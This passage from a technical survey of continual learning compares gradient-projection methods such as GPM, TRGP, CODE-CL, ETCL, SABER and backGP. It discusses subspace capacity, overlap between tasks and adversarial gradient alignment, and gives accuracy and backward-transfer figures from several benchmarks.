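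*Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) tests a sequence of tasks long enough for free space to run short. Each task is a request to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, and each gets its own directions in an adapter. The free subspace shrank steadily for about 15 requests, then levelled off near 23 dimensions. From about the sixteenth request, the shortage of space made the model less effective at removing further data, but its accuracy on the data it was supposed to keep held up until there were more than 24 requests.

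### Why counting dimensions is not enough

The number of free directions does not determine whether the network can learn the next task. The first version of *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026), posted in February, proposed a test that predicted failure if the number of directions in which the new task's loss curves exceeded a measure of remaining capacity. The September revision withdraws the test and gives counterexamples.

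In one counterexample to the withdrawn formula, a model has three weights $x$, $y$ and $z$. The old task's loss is $\tfrac12 z^2$, and the new task's loss depends only on $x$ and $y$. Gradient descent solves the new task by changing $x$ and $y$ without changing $z$. The formula predicted failure because it gave a remaining capacity of 1 and a requirement of 2.

A more careful count would not repair the test. In another example, all three weights start at zero and only $x$ may change, so exactly one direction is free. Two possible new tasks have the losses

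$$L_1 = \tfrac12\left((x-1)^2 + y^2\right), \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12\left(x^2 + (y-1)^2\right).$$

Both losses start at one half, have the same curvature, and reach zero at a distance of 1 from the start. Moving $x$ to 1 solves the first task. The second task cannot improve, because $y$ stays at zero and the loss is then $\tfrac12(x^2+1)$, which is smallest at the starting point. The projector keeps the whole gradient of the first task and deletes the whole gradient of the second, although the free subspace is the same for both.

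Learning can also become harder when no direction is lost. Okanohara considers a model with two weights that can both move throughout, but the response of one of them to a training signal is weakened by a factor $a$. Moving that weight a given distance in a given time then takes $1/a^2$ times as much signal energy, or a hundred times as much when $a$ is 0.1. A conceptor has a similar effect, since it leaves every direction open but may pass only a few per cent of the gradient along the ones that earlier tasks use most.

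In real networks, the directions that earlier tasks leave free tend to be among the less useful ones for new tasks. Saliencro and colleagues ranked the input directions of their vision transformer by how strongly earlier tasks had used them. The weakest 30% contained only 5.5% of the squared length of a new task's inputs, while the strongest 35% contained more than 80%. A method that confined updates to the weakest 30% would therefore have access to very little of the new task's signal.

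A more informative quantity than the number of free directions is the share of the new task's gradient that remains after projection,

$$\frac{\lVert G(I-P)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert G\rVert_F^2}.$$

It equals 1 for the first of Okanohara's two tasks and 0 for the second. An algorithm can compute it from the new data before training begins, but the value applies only to the first training step, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

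### Making room

The most direct way to give a layer more input directions is to widen the layer before it. Doubling a hidden layer from 100 to 200 units gives the next layer 200 input directions instead of 100, but the next layer's projector grows from 10,000 entries to 40,000. The first layer takes its inputs directly from the data, so giving it more directions requires an extra stage in front. In their experiment with 40 facial attributes, Zeng and colleagues passed 2,048 image features through 5,000 units with fixed random weights. Because the units are nonlinear, their activations can span more than 2,048 directions. The projector for these activations has 25 million entries, compared with 4.2 million for the original features.

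Growing the network does not guarantee higher accuracy. On twenty CIFAR-100 tasks of five related classes each, Saha and colleagues compared GPM's 57.72% accuracy with published scores for four methods that add weights as tasks arrive. The best of these reached 56.81% with 30% more weights than the original network, and another reached only 50.76% with 171% more. These weight counts do not include the directions that GPM stores.

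Zeng and colleagues suggest two ways to free space in a network of fixed size: increasing OWM's constant $\alpha$, which weakens the shield in every direction, or adding a forgetting factor, which multiplies the record of earlier inputs by a number slightly below 1 each time a new task arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a task's contribution shrinks to 35% of its original size over the next ten tasks. If no later task used a direction with activity 1, the leakage along it in a soft shield with aperture 4 would then rise from 5.9% to about 15%. Old tasks lose their protection over time, but those that share directions with recent tasks keep it longest.

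Some methods avoid running out of free directions by defining them relative to the other directions. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) looks for directions in which the model's current weights are weak, and stores nothing about earlier inputs. After ten tasks, the fullest layer still had about 314 of these directions. The paper describes the null space as "a low-energy spectral region, not a finite, empty container". Some region is always the weakest, but earlier tasks may use it to some extent, so the exact guarantee for old inputs does not apply.

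Compression addresses OGD's storage. Min, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *SketchOGD*, replace the growing list of gradients with a matrix $Y$ of fixed size, which has one row per weight and $k$ columns. For each new gradient $g$, the simplest version of the algorithm draws a vector $\omega$ of $k$ random numbers and sets

$$Y \leftarrow Y + g\,\omega^\top .$$

Every column of $Y$ is then a different random mixture of all the gradients so far, so it lies in the space that OGD would protect. Directions that many gradients share build up in the mixtures and are the most likely to be preserved. Before each task, the algorithm turns the columns into perpendicular directions and projects updates away from them. PCA-OGD also compresses gradients, but it must first hold a whole batch of them in memory, and its storage grows with every task.

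Min and colleagues tested how much accuracy this compression costs. The last two columns of the table use the same number of gradients.

| Benchmark | Plain SGD | 1,200 gradients chosen at random | 4,800 gradients compressed to 1,200 vectors | 4,800 gradients stored in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 79.2% | 84.7% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| Permuted MNIST | 73.4% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
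| Split MNIST | 60.4% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 64.9% | 67.2% | 67.4% | 67.5% |

Cutting the memory to a quarter lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, but accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than with 1,200 gradients chosen at random. Building the 1,200 vectors from 100,000 gradients raised accuracy on rotated MNIST only from 86.3% to 86.5%, although a variant that gives more weight to long gradients reached 87.6%.

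Storing a fixed number of vectors limits both memory use and the loss of capacity. The MNIST network had 113,610 weights, so 100,000 independent gradients would have blocked 88% of the weight space, whereas 1,200 vectors block about 1%. But all the tasks share those 1,200 directions, so each task gets less protection as the number of tasks grows.

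## Tasks that need the same directions

Free directions are of little use to a new task whose inputs lie almost entirely in the protected subspace. The weights along the protected directions may hold knowledge that the new task could use. Shielding lets the new task use that knowledge but not adjust it.

### Measuring the overlap

He and Jaeger measured how far two tasks share directions with a formula from Jaeger's earlier work on recurrent networks. For the conceptors $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the two tasks, it simplifies to

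$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_1C_2)}{\lVert C_1\rVert_F\,\lVert C_2\rVert_F},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The overlap $\rho$ is 0 if the two tasks use orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one conceptor is a multiple of the other. For two lines in a plane it equals the squared cosine of the angle between them.

He and Jaeger computed the overlap from raw pixels. It averaged about 0.3 between the original MNIST images and a permuted version, and was about 0.95 between digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. For two lines, these overlaps correspond to angles of 57 and 13 degrees.

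They also removed the directions that the digits 5 to 9 use from images of 0 to 4, as the shield does, and what was left was much less legible than the part they had removed. When they removed the directions of the permuted images instead, the digits were easier to tell apart in what was left. A network that learns 0 to 4 after 5 to 9 therefore has to correct its first-layer errors using faint remnants of the images. CAB still reached about 95% on this test, probably in part because its soft shield lets some of the gradient through along shared directions.

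The overlap can be misleading when one task uses far more directions than the other. Suppose earlier tasks use 100 directions fully and a new task uses only 10 of them. The overlap is then $10/\sqrt{100\cdot 10} \approx 0.32$, about the same as for the original and permuted digits, but a hard shield would block all of the new task's updates.

He and Jaeger left open how to adjust the weights when tasks lie in the same subspace and how to benefit from similarity between tasks.

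### Agreement, rescaling and contradiction

The harm caused by a shared direction depends on what the new task requires of it. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and an earlier task trained it to map $(1,0,0)$ to $(2,0)$. The first input axis is now protected. The table shows three possible new tasks whose inputs all lie on that axis.

| Relation to the old task | New input | Output needed | Output from the old weights |
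|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Rescaling | (−1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Contradiction | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) |

The overlap is 1 for all three tasks, and a hard shield blocks every update. For the task that agrees, this does no harm because the old weights already give the right answer. The rescaling task fails under the shield, although the old weights would solve it if the network multiplied their output by −1. In the contradictory task, the same input needs two different answers, so the network needs information about which task it is performing.

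### Rotating the inputs for each task

The context module from Zeng and colleagues addresses contradiction. It is an extra layer between the image features $f$ and the classifier:

$$y = c \odot \max(0,\, W_{\text{in}}^\top f),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights $W_{\text{in}}$ are random and never change. The context vector $c$ contains random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each task. OWM trains only the classifier weights that read $y$.

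For example, suppose an image activates two units equally, giving $(1,1)$. One task's context $(1,\,0.2)$ changes this to $(1,\,0.2)$, and another's context $(0.2,\,1)$ changes it to $(0.2,\,1)$. A classifier with weights of about $(2.29,\,-1.46)$ then outputs 2 in the first context and −1 in the second. Without the context, its output would be the same for both tasks.

The module rotates each input by a moderate angle. For two independent contexts, the cosine between the two versions of the same image is about $\tfrac14/\tfrac13 = 0.75$, or 41 degrees. If the shield protects the old version, 44% of the new version's squared length remains available for learning. After 39 earlier contexts, about 26% of it lies outside the span of the 39 old versions. Other images take up more directions, so the module's expansion from 2,048 features to 5,000 units helps. Contexts made of random values of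 1 and −1 would rotate the inputs by nearly a right angle.

In the experiment with 40 facial attributes, the single classifier's accuracy came very close to that of 40 separate classifiers trained together. The single classifier approached its best accuracy after about 20 faces when telling men from women, and after about 100 for harder attributes such as attractiveness. However, the network that produced the features had already trained on all 40 attributes at once, so the experiment tested sequential learning only in the final classifier.

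The network needs the right context vector at test time, which in effect identifies the task. Zeng and colleagues suggest that another network could learn to infer the context from cues in the environment, but they did not build one.

A separate output for each attribute would be simpler. Zeng and colleagues object that the number of outputs would keep growing and that forgetting would still occur in any trained hidden layer below them, though their face experiment had no such layer. Forty separate outputs would have needed about 82,000 weights, whereas the context module has about ten million fixed ones. The module is therefore more useful where many contexts must share trained layers. It also rotates the inputs of every task, including tasks that agree, so it reduces interference without helping a new task reuse old knowledge.

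### Rescaling old knowledge with TRGP

Trust Region Gradient Projection (TRGP) extends GPM to tasks that need a rescaled version of an old mapping. *TRGP* motivates the method with two toy examples. In the first, the new task keeps the old task's labels but reverses the signs of its inputs. The inputs of both tasks span the same subspace, so GPM removes the whole gradient and leaves the weights at $W$, although $-W$ would solve the new task. In the second, the two tasks have orthogonal inputs, so GPM leaves the gradient unchanged.

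For each new task, TRGP works as follows.

1. Compute the new task's gradient on one batch, before any training.
2. In each layer, project this gradient onto the subspace of each old task. Select up to two old tasks for which the projection keeps at least half of the gradient's length, choosing those with the largest projections. *TRGP* calls the selected tasks the trust region.
3. For each selected task $j$, whose directions are the columns of $B_j$, create a small square matrix $Q_j$ that starts as the identity. Run the new task with the weights
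$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + \sum_j \left( W B_j Q_j B_j^\top - W B_j B_j^\top \right).$$
4. Train $W$ and the matrices $Q_j$ together, removing all old directions from the gradient of $W$ as in GPM.

The formula replaces the old weights along the selected directions with a rescaled copy, which only the new task uses. In the example with reversed signs, $Q = -I$ gives the right answer without changing $W$.

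Rescaling cannot resolve every conflict. Along the old directions, the new task's responses are the columns of $WB_jQ_j$, which are combinations of the responses $WB_j$ that the old weights already produce. In the contradictory example above, a scaling factor $q$ gives the output $(2q,0)$, which cannot equal $(0,3)$. *TRGP* states that scaling can reach every point in the old subspace. This holds for a single output unit with nonzero old weights, but all the units in a layer share the same $Q_j$.

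The selection step gave sensible results on the sequence of five datasets. When the network reached the clothing images, the selection step picked the handwritten digits or the typeface letters for almost every layer, instead of the colour photographs or house numbers. Choosing old tasks separately for each layer also raised accuracy on ten-task split CIFAR-100 to 74.46%, compared with 73.25% when all layers had to use the same old tasks.

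The next table gives the results from *TRGP*. BWT is in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPM accuracy | GPM BWT | TRGP accuracy | TRGP BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 93.91% | −3 | 96.34% | −0.8 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.48% | −0.9 | 74.46% | −0.9 |
| Five datasets | 91.22% | −1 | 93.56% | −0.04 |
| Split miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 60.41% | −0.7 | 61.78% | −0.5 |

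The gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points have different causes. On split CIFAR-100, forgetting did not change, so the whole gain came from learning new tasks better. On permuted MNIST, accuracy on each task just after learning it rose by only 0.17 points on average, so almost all of the gain came from reduced forgetting. On this benchmark, TRGP also has to be given the permutation at test time to choose the right scaling matrices, while GPM did not need this information.

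On the five datasets, TRGP reached 80.9% on the first task just after learning it, compared with 78.3% for GPM. Neither method shields or rescales anything during the first task, so the difference must come from the training procedure or from chance. TRGP's runs allowed up to 200 passes through each task's data, twice as many as the original GPM runs. Part of the reported gain on this benchmark may therefore not come from rescaling.

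*Learning in the Null Space* later reran the comparison and still found similar gains. TRGP scored 75.21% on split CIFAR-100 and 92.78% on the five datasets, while GPM scored 71.63% and 90.61%.

TRGP stores no old examples, but it has to keep each task's directions and scaling matrices. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 100 directions per task, this adds roughly 215,000 numbers to GPM's memory for each task.

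### Finding individual shared directions with CODE-CL

TRGP selects whole tasks, even if the new task shares only a few of their directions. *CODE-CL* (Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy, 2024) selects individual directions instead. In each layer, it keeps one running conceptor for all earlier tasks. Before a new task, it computes a second conceptor from that task's inputs and combines the two with the AND operation, which finds directions that both use strongly. If both conceptors keep 90% along a direction, the combined conceptor keeps 82%. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, the combined conceptor keeps 10%.

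CODE-CL takes the $K$ strongest shared directions, the columns of $U$, and trains a $K \times K$ matrix $M$ for the new task:

$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + W U M U^\top .$$

This has the same form as TRGP's formula, with $M$ in place of $Q - I$. Like TRGP, it therefore works for tasks that need old responses rescaled or recombined, but fails on contradictions that need a response the old weights never produce. CODE-CL also differs from TRGP by shielding $W$ with the running conceptor, which weakens updates along old directions instead of removing them.

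Apolinario and colleagues compared CODE-CL with their own runs of GPM and TRGP, using a separate output layer for each task. In the last row of the table, neighbouring tasks share some classes. For example, the first task contains classes 0 to 9 and the second contains classes 5 to 14.

| Benchmark | GPM | TRGP | CODE-CL | GPM BWT | TRGP BWT | CODE-CL BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.06% | 75.24% | 77.21% | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
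| Split miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 66.26% | 65.08% | 71.16% | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Five datasets | 90.70% | 92.81% | 93.51% | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 with shared classes, 7 tasks | 71.62% | 74.77% | 76.89% | −0.34 | −0.06 | −1.01 |

CODE-CL is about 3 to 5 points more accurate than GPM on every benchmark. It forgets slightly more than GPM on both CIFAR-100 sequences, so its advantage there comes from learning new tasks better. These runs did not reproduce TRGP's gain over GPM on miniImageNet.

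Sharing classes between tasks barely changed the gains over GPM. CODE-CL led GPM by 5.3 points with shared classes and 5.2 points on ordinary split CIFAR-100, and TRGP led it by 3.2 points in both cases. Tasks built from these photographs probably need mostly the same directions whether or not they share classes.

Much of CODE-CL's gain on photographs may come from the soft shield. Apolinario and colleagues also tested scaled gradient projection, which shrinks the gradient along old directions but adds no matrices for new tasks. On split CIFAR-100, it reached 75.69% and beat GPM by 3.6 points, compared with CODE-CL's margin of 5.2 points. It also beat TRGP on miniImageNet, with 68.50%.

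Rescaling contributed more on the five datasets, where scaled gradient projection did slightly worse than GPM. A CODE-CL network scored 91.67% there with no shared directions ($K=0$), 92.70% with 20, and 93.32% with 80. These runs used a smaller aperture than the ones in the table.

CODE-CL also scored higher than joint training on miniImageNet, which Apolinario and colleagues attribute to earlier tasks helping later ones. But they took the joint-training score of 69.46% from the original GPM study, where GPM scored about six points lower than it did in their own runs. Joint training might well have scored higher too if they had rerun it.

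CODE-CL's rule for deciding whether a new task overlaps enough with earlier ones can understate the overlap when there are many earlier tasks. It divides the mean singular value of the shared conceptor by that of the running conceptor, and the running conceptor's mean grows as tasks accumulate. Suppose a new task uses 20 directions, all of them already in use, so it is completely blocked. The ratio is 0.2 if earlier tasks occupy 100 directions, but only 0.04 if they occupy 500. Dividing by the mean singular value of the new task's own conceptor would avoid this. Apolinario and colleagues found that lower thresholds for the ratio improved performance, which fits this explanation.

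Like TRGP, CODE-CL needs the task's identity at test time and stores extra numbers for every task. With $K = 80$, a layer with 2,048 inputs needs about 170,000 extra numbers per task. On split CIFAR-100, CODE-CL used half as much GPU memory as TRGP and took slightly less time.

### Subspaces for classes instead of tasks

Pooling all of a task's inputs can leave some of its classes unprotected. Suppose one class's inputs lie along the first axis, with a total squared length of 96, and another's lie along the second, with a total of 4. GPM with a threshold of 0.95 protects only the first axis, so later tasks can overwrite everything the layer does for the second class. *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning* applies the threshold to each class separately, which protects both axes.

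The extra protection leaves fewer directions for later tasks to use. The method therefore merges classes with similar average activations, so that they share a set of directions. It also adds a contrastive loss, which trains the network to give an image and an altered copy similar features that differ from those of other images. The loss is meant to produce more useful features from the limited updates that the shield allows.

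| Method on ten-task split CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.25% | +0.17 |
| Separate subspace for each class | 69.19% | −0.08 |
| Similar classes merged | 72.61% | −1.64 |
| Similar classes merged, with contrastive loss | 74.26% | −0.37 |

In *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning*, giving each class its own subspace lowered accuracy to three points below GPM's. GPM showed no forgetting in this comparison, so the stricter protection had none to prevent. Merging similar classes brought accuracy back to GPM's level, and accuracy clearly exceeded that level only after the contrastive loss was added. The paper credits its lead over GPM to the class subspaces, but the contrastive loss might improve GPM just as much. Running GPM with the same loss would show whether it does.

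The method changes which directions the shield blocks, but provides no way to reuse a blocked direction. *G2LoRA* (2026) also organizes subspaces by category and uses them to model both conflict and transfer between tasks, in this case for graphs whose nodes contain text.

### Improving earlier tasks through later ones

When tasks need similar weight updates, training on later data could also correct mistakes on earlier tasks. GEM allows such improvements, and several methods from 2026 deliberately try to produce them.

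*Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Enhanced Task Continual Learning (ETCL), which mostly protects individual weights instead of directions. For each task, ETCL learns a binary mask that selects a small share of the network's weights. ETCL freezes those weights once the task ends, but later tasks can include them in their own masks.

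To decide whether two tasks are similar, ETCL compares the main directions of their activations in two networks, the trained one and an untrained one with random weights. It treats them as similar if, relative to the other old tasks, they are closer together in the trained network than in the untrained one. It then uses the most similar old task to guide the new task's first update. During training, it also adjusts the output layers of similar old tasks, with a loss that pulls their weights and the new task's output weights towards each other. GPM's projection limits the damage from these adjustments.

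Wang, Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of task sequence. The dissimilar sequences are familiar benchmarks such as permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100. In the similar sequences, each task contains one person's handwriting, or photographs of one celebrity, smiling or not. The mixed sequences combine both kinds. The table shows averages over all sequences of each kind.

| Sequences | GPM | TRGP | ETCL | GPM BWT | ETCL BWT |
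|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar (5) | 75.02% | 76.47% | 80.89% | −3 | 0 |
| Similar (4) | 78.94% | 76.27% | 84.25% | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Mixed (2) | 68.99% | 68.73% | 73.56% | 0.0 | +1.3 |

ETCL is 4.6 to 5.9 points more accurate than GPM. It freezes each task's weights, so its backward transfer (BWT) on dissimilar tasks is zero. GPM's BWT on these tasks looks too low, since it includes −3 points on split CIFAR-100, where BWT was zero in the original study.

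More surprisingly, GPM beat TRGP by 2.7 points on similar tasks and separate networks for each task by 5.7 points, even though it has no mechanism for reusing old knowledge. Later tasks can still use the features an earlier task learned when the shield freezes them, and similar tasks can use them without modification. TRGP's scaling matrices add parameters that each task has to learn from its own data, which may be a disadvantage when the old features need little rescaling.

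Backward improvement accounts for a small part of ETCL's gain. On similar tasks, later training raised accuracy on earlier tasks by 1.1 points on average, while knowledge from earlier tasks raised accuracy on new ones by 10.6 points. On one sequence of ten handwriting tasks, GPM improved accuracy on earlier tasks by 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for ETCL.

The loss that pulls output layers together also seems to help mainly with new tasks. Removing it from ETCL on the same ten tasks lowered accuracy from 80.32% to 69.37%, and the 1.4 points of backward improvement could explain only a small part of that drop.

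ETCL keeps no old examples, but it needs a mask with one bit per weight for each task, a separate output layer for each task, and the stored directions from both networks. It works only if the network receives the task's identity at test time.

Tiwari and Ji (2026), in *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, pursue the same aim in language models with a method called SABER. The model itself stays frozen, and each task trains only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input text. Other prompt methods freeze each prompt when its task ends. SABER continues to adjust an old prompt $u$ with the gradient $g$ of the new task's loss, after removing the directions $U$ that were most important in the old task's training:

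$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,(I - UU^\top)\,g .$$

SABER adjusts only the prompts of related tasks. In one version, two tasks count as related if at least a tenth of the new gradient's length lies in the old task's subspace and the tasks' average gradients point in broadly the same direction. Another version, which takes less memory, compares the two tasks' losses with and without the old prompt.

Tiwari and Ji prove that small enough steps of this kind cannot raise the new task's loss, which is also true of other projected gradient steps. Their theorem does not establish that the old task improves, and a step orthogonal to every old loss gradient would leave the old training loss unchanged to first order. Any improvement on the old task must come from something else, perhaps from changes along directions that its limited training data did not determine well.

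The paper's experiments still support removing the old directions. Over six pairs of tasks, updates outside the old subspace raised accuracy on the earlier task by an average of 2.2 points. Updates confined to the old subspace lowered it by 0.7, and unrestricted updates raised it by 0.7. The effect of unrestricted updates depends heavily on the set-up. Training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on IMDb film reviews by 4.4 points in one experiment and raised it by 1.0 in another.

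On sequences of 15 language tasks with the model T5-Large, SABER had a BWT between +0.9 and +3.1 points, while all seven methods that Tiwari and Ji compared it with had a negative BWT. They did not compare it with GPM. On one of the two benchmarks, BWT fell from +1.95 to −1.78 when SABER adjusted old prompts without checking whether the tasks were related, and to −0.75 when it checked but did not project the updates. SABER needs no old examples, but it added 34% to the training time for T5-Large and 44% for the larger LLaMA-2-7B when it selected prompts by their gradients.

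## How much forgetting remains, and how other methods compare

Most shielded networks lose some accuracy on earlier tasks as they learn new ones, and the loss can be large in newer architectures. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPM to train ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, on twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 18 points. Saha and colleagues had measured no forgetting on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a smaller, older network.

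### Why new gradients line up with sensitive directions

After training, the loss on a task usually curves steeply along a few directions in weight space and is almost flat along the rest. A random change to the weights would mostly follow the flat directions and do little harm. But Peng and colleagues found that nearly 10% of a new task's update lay along the steepest 0.06% of the old task's directions. They call this adversarial alignment, because someone trying to destroy performance on the old task would choose the same directions.

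Let $\Delta$ be the change in all $n$ weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. The alignment compares the curvature along the update with the average curvature over all directions:

$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta \,/\, \lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(H)/n} .$$

If the network has converged on the old task, the old loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{n} .$$

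A random change to the weights has an $\alpha$ of 1 on average. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was around 1,000, so an update did about a thousand times as much damage as a random change of the same length. The slope of the old loss explained almost none of this damage and sometimes predicted an improvement.

Similarity between the tasks cannot fully account for the alignment. It also appeared when a network that had learned to classify photographs went on to judge the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues trace it to the old weights, which shape both the new gradient and the old task's sensitivity. Their theory uses a deep linear network, one with several weight matrices and no nonlinear functions between them. For a given layer, let $W_{\text{before}}$ be the product of the earlier weight matrices and $W_{\text{after}}$ the product of the later ones. A new input $x$ with output error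 $e$ gives that layer the gradient

$$W_{\text{after}}^\top\, e\,\left(W_{\text{before}}\,x\right)^\top ,$$

and a step against this gradient changes the network's output for an old input $z$ by

$$-\eta\,\left(x^\top W_{\text{before}}^\top W_{\text{before}}\, z\right)\; W_{\text{after}}W_{\text{after}}^\top\, e .$$

Both products appear twice, once in computing the gradient and once in computing its effect on the old output, so any direction they amplify is amplified twice.

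For example, suppose $W_{\text{after}}$ doubles one of 100 directions and shrinks the other 99 to a tenth. An error of 1 along each of the 100 directions gives a gradient of 2 along the first and 0.1 along each of the others. An update along this gradient changes the old output about 64 times as much, in squared length, as a random update of the same length.

Trained weights tend to have such uneven strengths because a ten-class task needs only about ten strong directions, and weight decay shrinks the rest. Multiplying several such matrices widens the gap between strong and weak directions, so depth makes the alignment worse. Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on $\alpha$ at the first step of the new task. With 784 inputs, square layers and ten equally strong directions, the bound is about 0.5 for one layer, 78 for two and 157 for four. The bound therefore doesn't imply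 any alignment for a single layer.

The theory assumes that the new task is a randomly rotated copy of the old one. For ordinary nonlinear networks, the evidence is the measured alignment, not a proof.

### The part that input projection leaves in place

Projection on layer inputs removes the strong directions that come from the forward pass, through $W_{\text{before}}$, but not those that come from the backward pass, through $W_{\text{after}}$. In Peng and colleagues' measurements, Adam-NSCL reduced the alignment from about 1,000 to about 100.

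Practical methods treat weakly used directions as free to update, so a weight update $\Delta W$ still produces a small response $\Delta W z$ to an earlier task's input $z$. That response tends to lie in the output directions that later layers amplify most. The problem is worst in the first layers, which have the most layers after them. If the projection were exact, the backward pass would not matter, because $\Delta W z$ would be zero and later layers would have nothing to amplify.

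Peng and colleagues' correction, backGP, adds a second projector on the output side. After each task it adds up $\delta\delta^\top$ over the task's examples, where $\delta$ is the layer's error vector. It then finds the weakest directions of the running total, builds a projector $B$ onto them, and replaces the gradient $G$ by

$$B\,G\,(I-P).$$

An update can now avoid harming performance on an old example either by leaving the layer's response to it unchanged or by changing that response only in directions that barely affect the old loss. But $\delta$, like the loss gradient, nearly vanishes for confidently classified examples, so OGD's output gradients might represent old examples more evenly.

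The table gives final accuracy on twenty-task split CIFAR-100, with the mean change in accuracy on earlier tasks (BWT) in brackets. Each task had its own output layer. The middle column gives results with spectral regularization, a penalty on $\lVert WW^\top - I\rVert_F^2$ that keeps a layer's singular values similar.

| Method | Input projection only | With spectral regularization | With backGP as well |
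|---|---|---|---|
| Adam-NSCL | 76.0% (−14.0) | 82.9% (−10.7) | 90.3% (−0.9) |
| GPM | 70.0% (−18.1) | 77.6% (−14.9) | 89.8% (−0.4) |
| Scaled gradient projection | 77.9% (−10.5) | 86.6% (−5.9) | 91.4% (−1.2) |

Across these methods and three benchmarks, the full combination raised accuracy by an average of 12.7 points and reduced forgetting by 10.8. More than half of the accuracy gain came from spectral regularization. BackGP added 5.9 points of accuracy and accounted for 8.1 points of the reduction in forgetting. It lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks by about 2 points because it blocks more of each update. Adding backGP did not reduce the size of the updates or the average curvature of the old loss, which supports the view that it works by reducing alignment.

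With Adam-NSCL, the newer network learned each of the twenty tasks about ten points better than the 18-layer network in the original study, but it forgot more, so its final accuracy was almost the same (76.03% against 75.95%). Low forgetting in older experiments may partly reflect networks that had learned less. Peng and colleagues had to freeze several parts of the newer network after the first task, including one linear layer in every block. Without this freezing, the existing projection methods still forgot catastrophically.

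### Replay and penalties when the task is known

Saha and colleagues compared GPM with replay, EWC and hard attention to the task (HAT), which learns a mask for each task to protect the units that task relies on. The network was given the task's identity at test time except on permuted MNIST, where HAT cannot run.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet | Five datasets |
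|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 93.9% | 72.5% | 60.4% | 91.2% |
| HAT | – | 72.1% | 59.8% | 91.3% |
| Replay | 87.2% | 71.7% | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| EWC | 90.0% | 68.8% | 52.0% | 88.6% |

GPM and HAT perform almost equally well, and replay is only slightly worse on the two photographic benchmarks. On permuted MNIST, GPM led replay by 6.7 points with five passes through the data but by only 1.1 with one pass, because replay forgot more with longer training.

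The memory allowance again favoured GPM. On CIFAR-100, replay could store 2,000 images, while GPM's maximum memory was equivalent to about 7,600 images. Storing more images would probably have helped replay and might have put it ahead.

### Classes that never appear together

Shielding does much worse when the network must choose among the classes of all tasks. This is partly because training never compares the scores of new and old classes on old images, and partly because of the features the network learns.

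Suppose the first task is to tell cats from cars and the second is to tell dogs from aeroplanes. A feature that detects fur solves both tasks. Perfect shielding would preserve this feature but would not teach the network to tell cats from dogs, because the feature responds equally to both and neither task requires the network to learn the difference. Joint training would require it, because cats and dogs appear in the same batches with different labels.

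Saha and colleagues concede that replay can do better here, based on a test in which GPM learned the ten MNIST digits one at a time and then had to choose among all ten. The other scores come from the study that introduced the deep generative dual memory network, which trains a second model to imitate old examples and replays the imitations.

| Method | Accuracy | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep generative dual memory network | 81.80% | −15 |
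| GPM | 70.67% | −26 |
| Deep generative replay | 59.60% | −43 |
| EWC | 10.00% | −100 |

GPM outperformed the simpler form of generative replay. Generated images can be poor substitutes for real ones. But GPM scored 11 points lower than the better replay method on images much simpler than photographs.

### A comparison in one library

Differences in code and tuning make published scores hard to compare. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, put 19 methods into one software library with shared training and evaluation code. They first checked their versions against the original results. On ten-task split CIFAR-100 with the task known, GPM reached 74.43% (originally 72.48%) and TRGP 78.22% (originally 74.46%).

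Their main comparisons concern class-incremental learning. The first three columns of the table below come from a strict test in which the network trained on each example once, in batches of ten. The fourth column uses a sequence of five datasets, and the last mixes the classes of those datasets at random, so one task might contain a digit, a dog and an aeroplane. All figures are final accuracies. ER-ACE is a replay method designed to limit abrupt changes in features, and learning without forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the network's outputs.

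| Method | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Five datasets | Five datasets, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | replay | 48.4% | 24.7% | 20.6% | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| iCaRL | replay | 42.8% | 16.2% | 10.5% | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| LUCIR | replay | 23.6% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 66.7% | 49.5% |
| GPM | projection | 29.2% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| TRGP | projection | 27.1% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
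| LwF | penalty | 26.6% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 39.8% | 54.9% |
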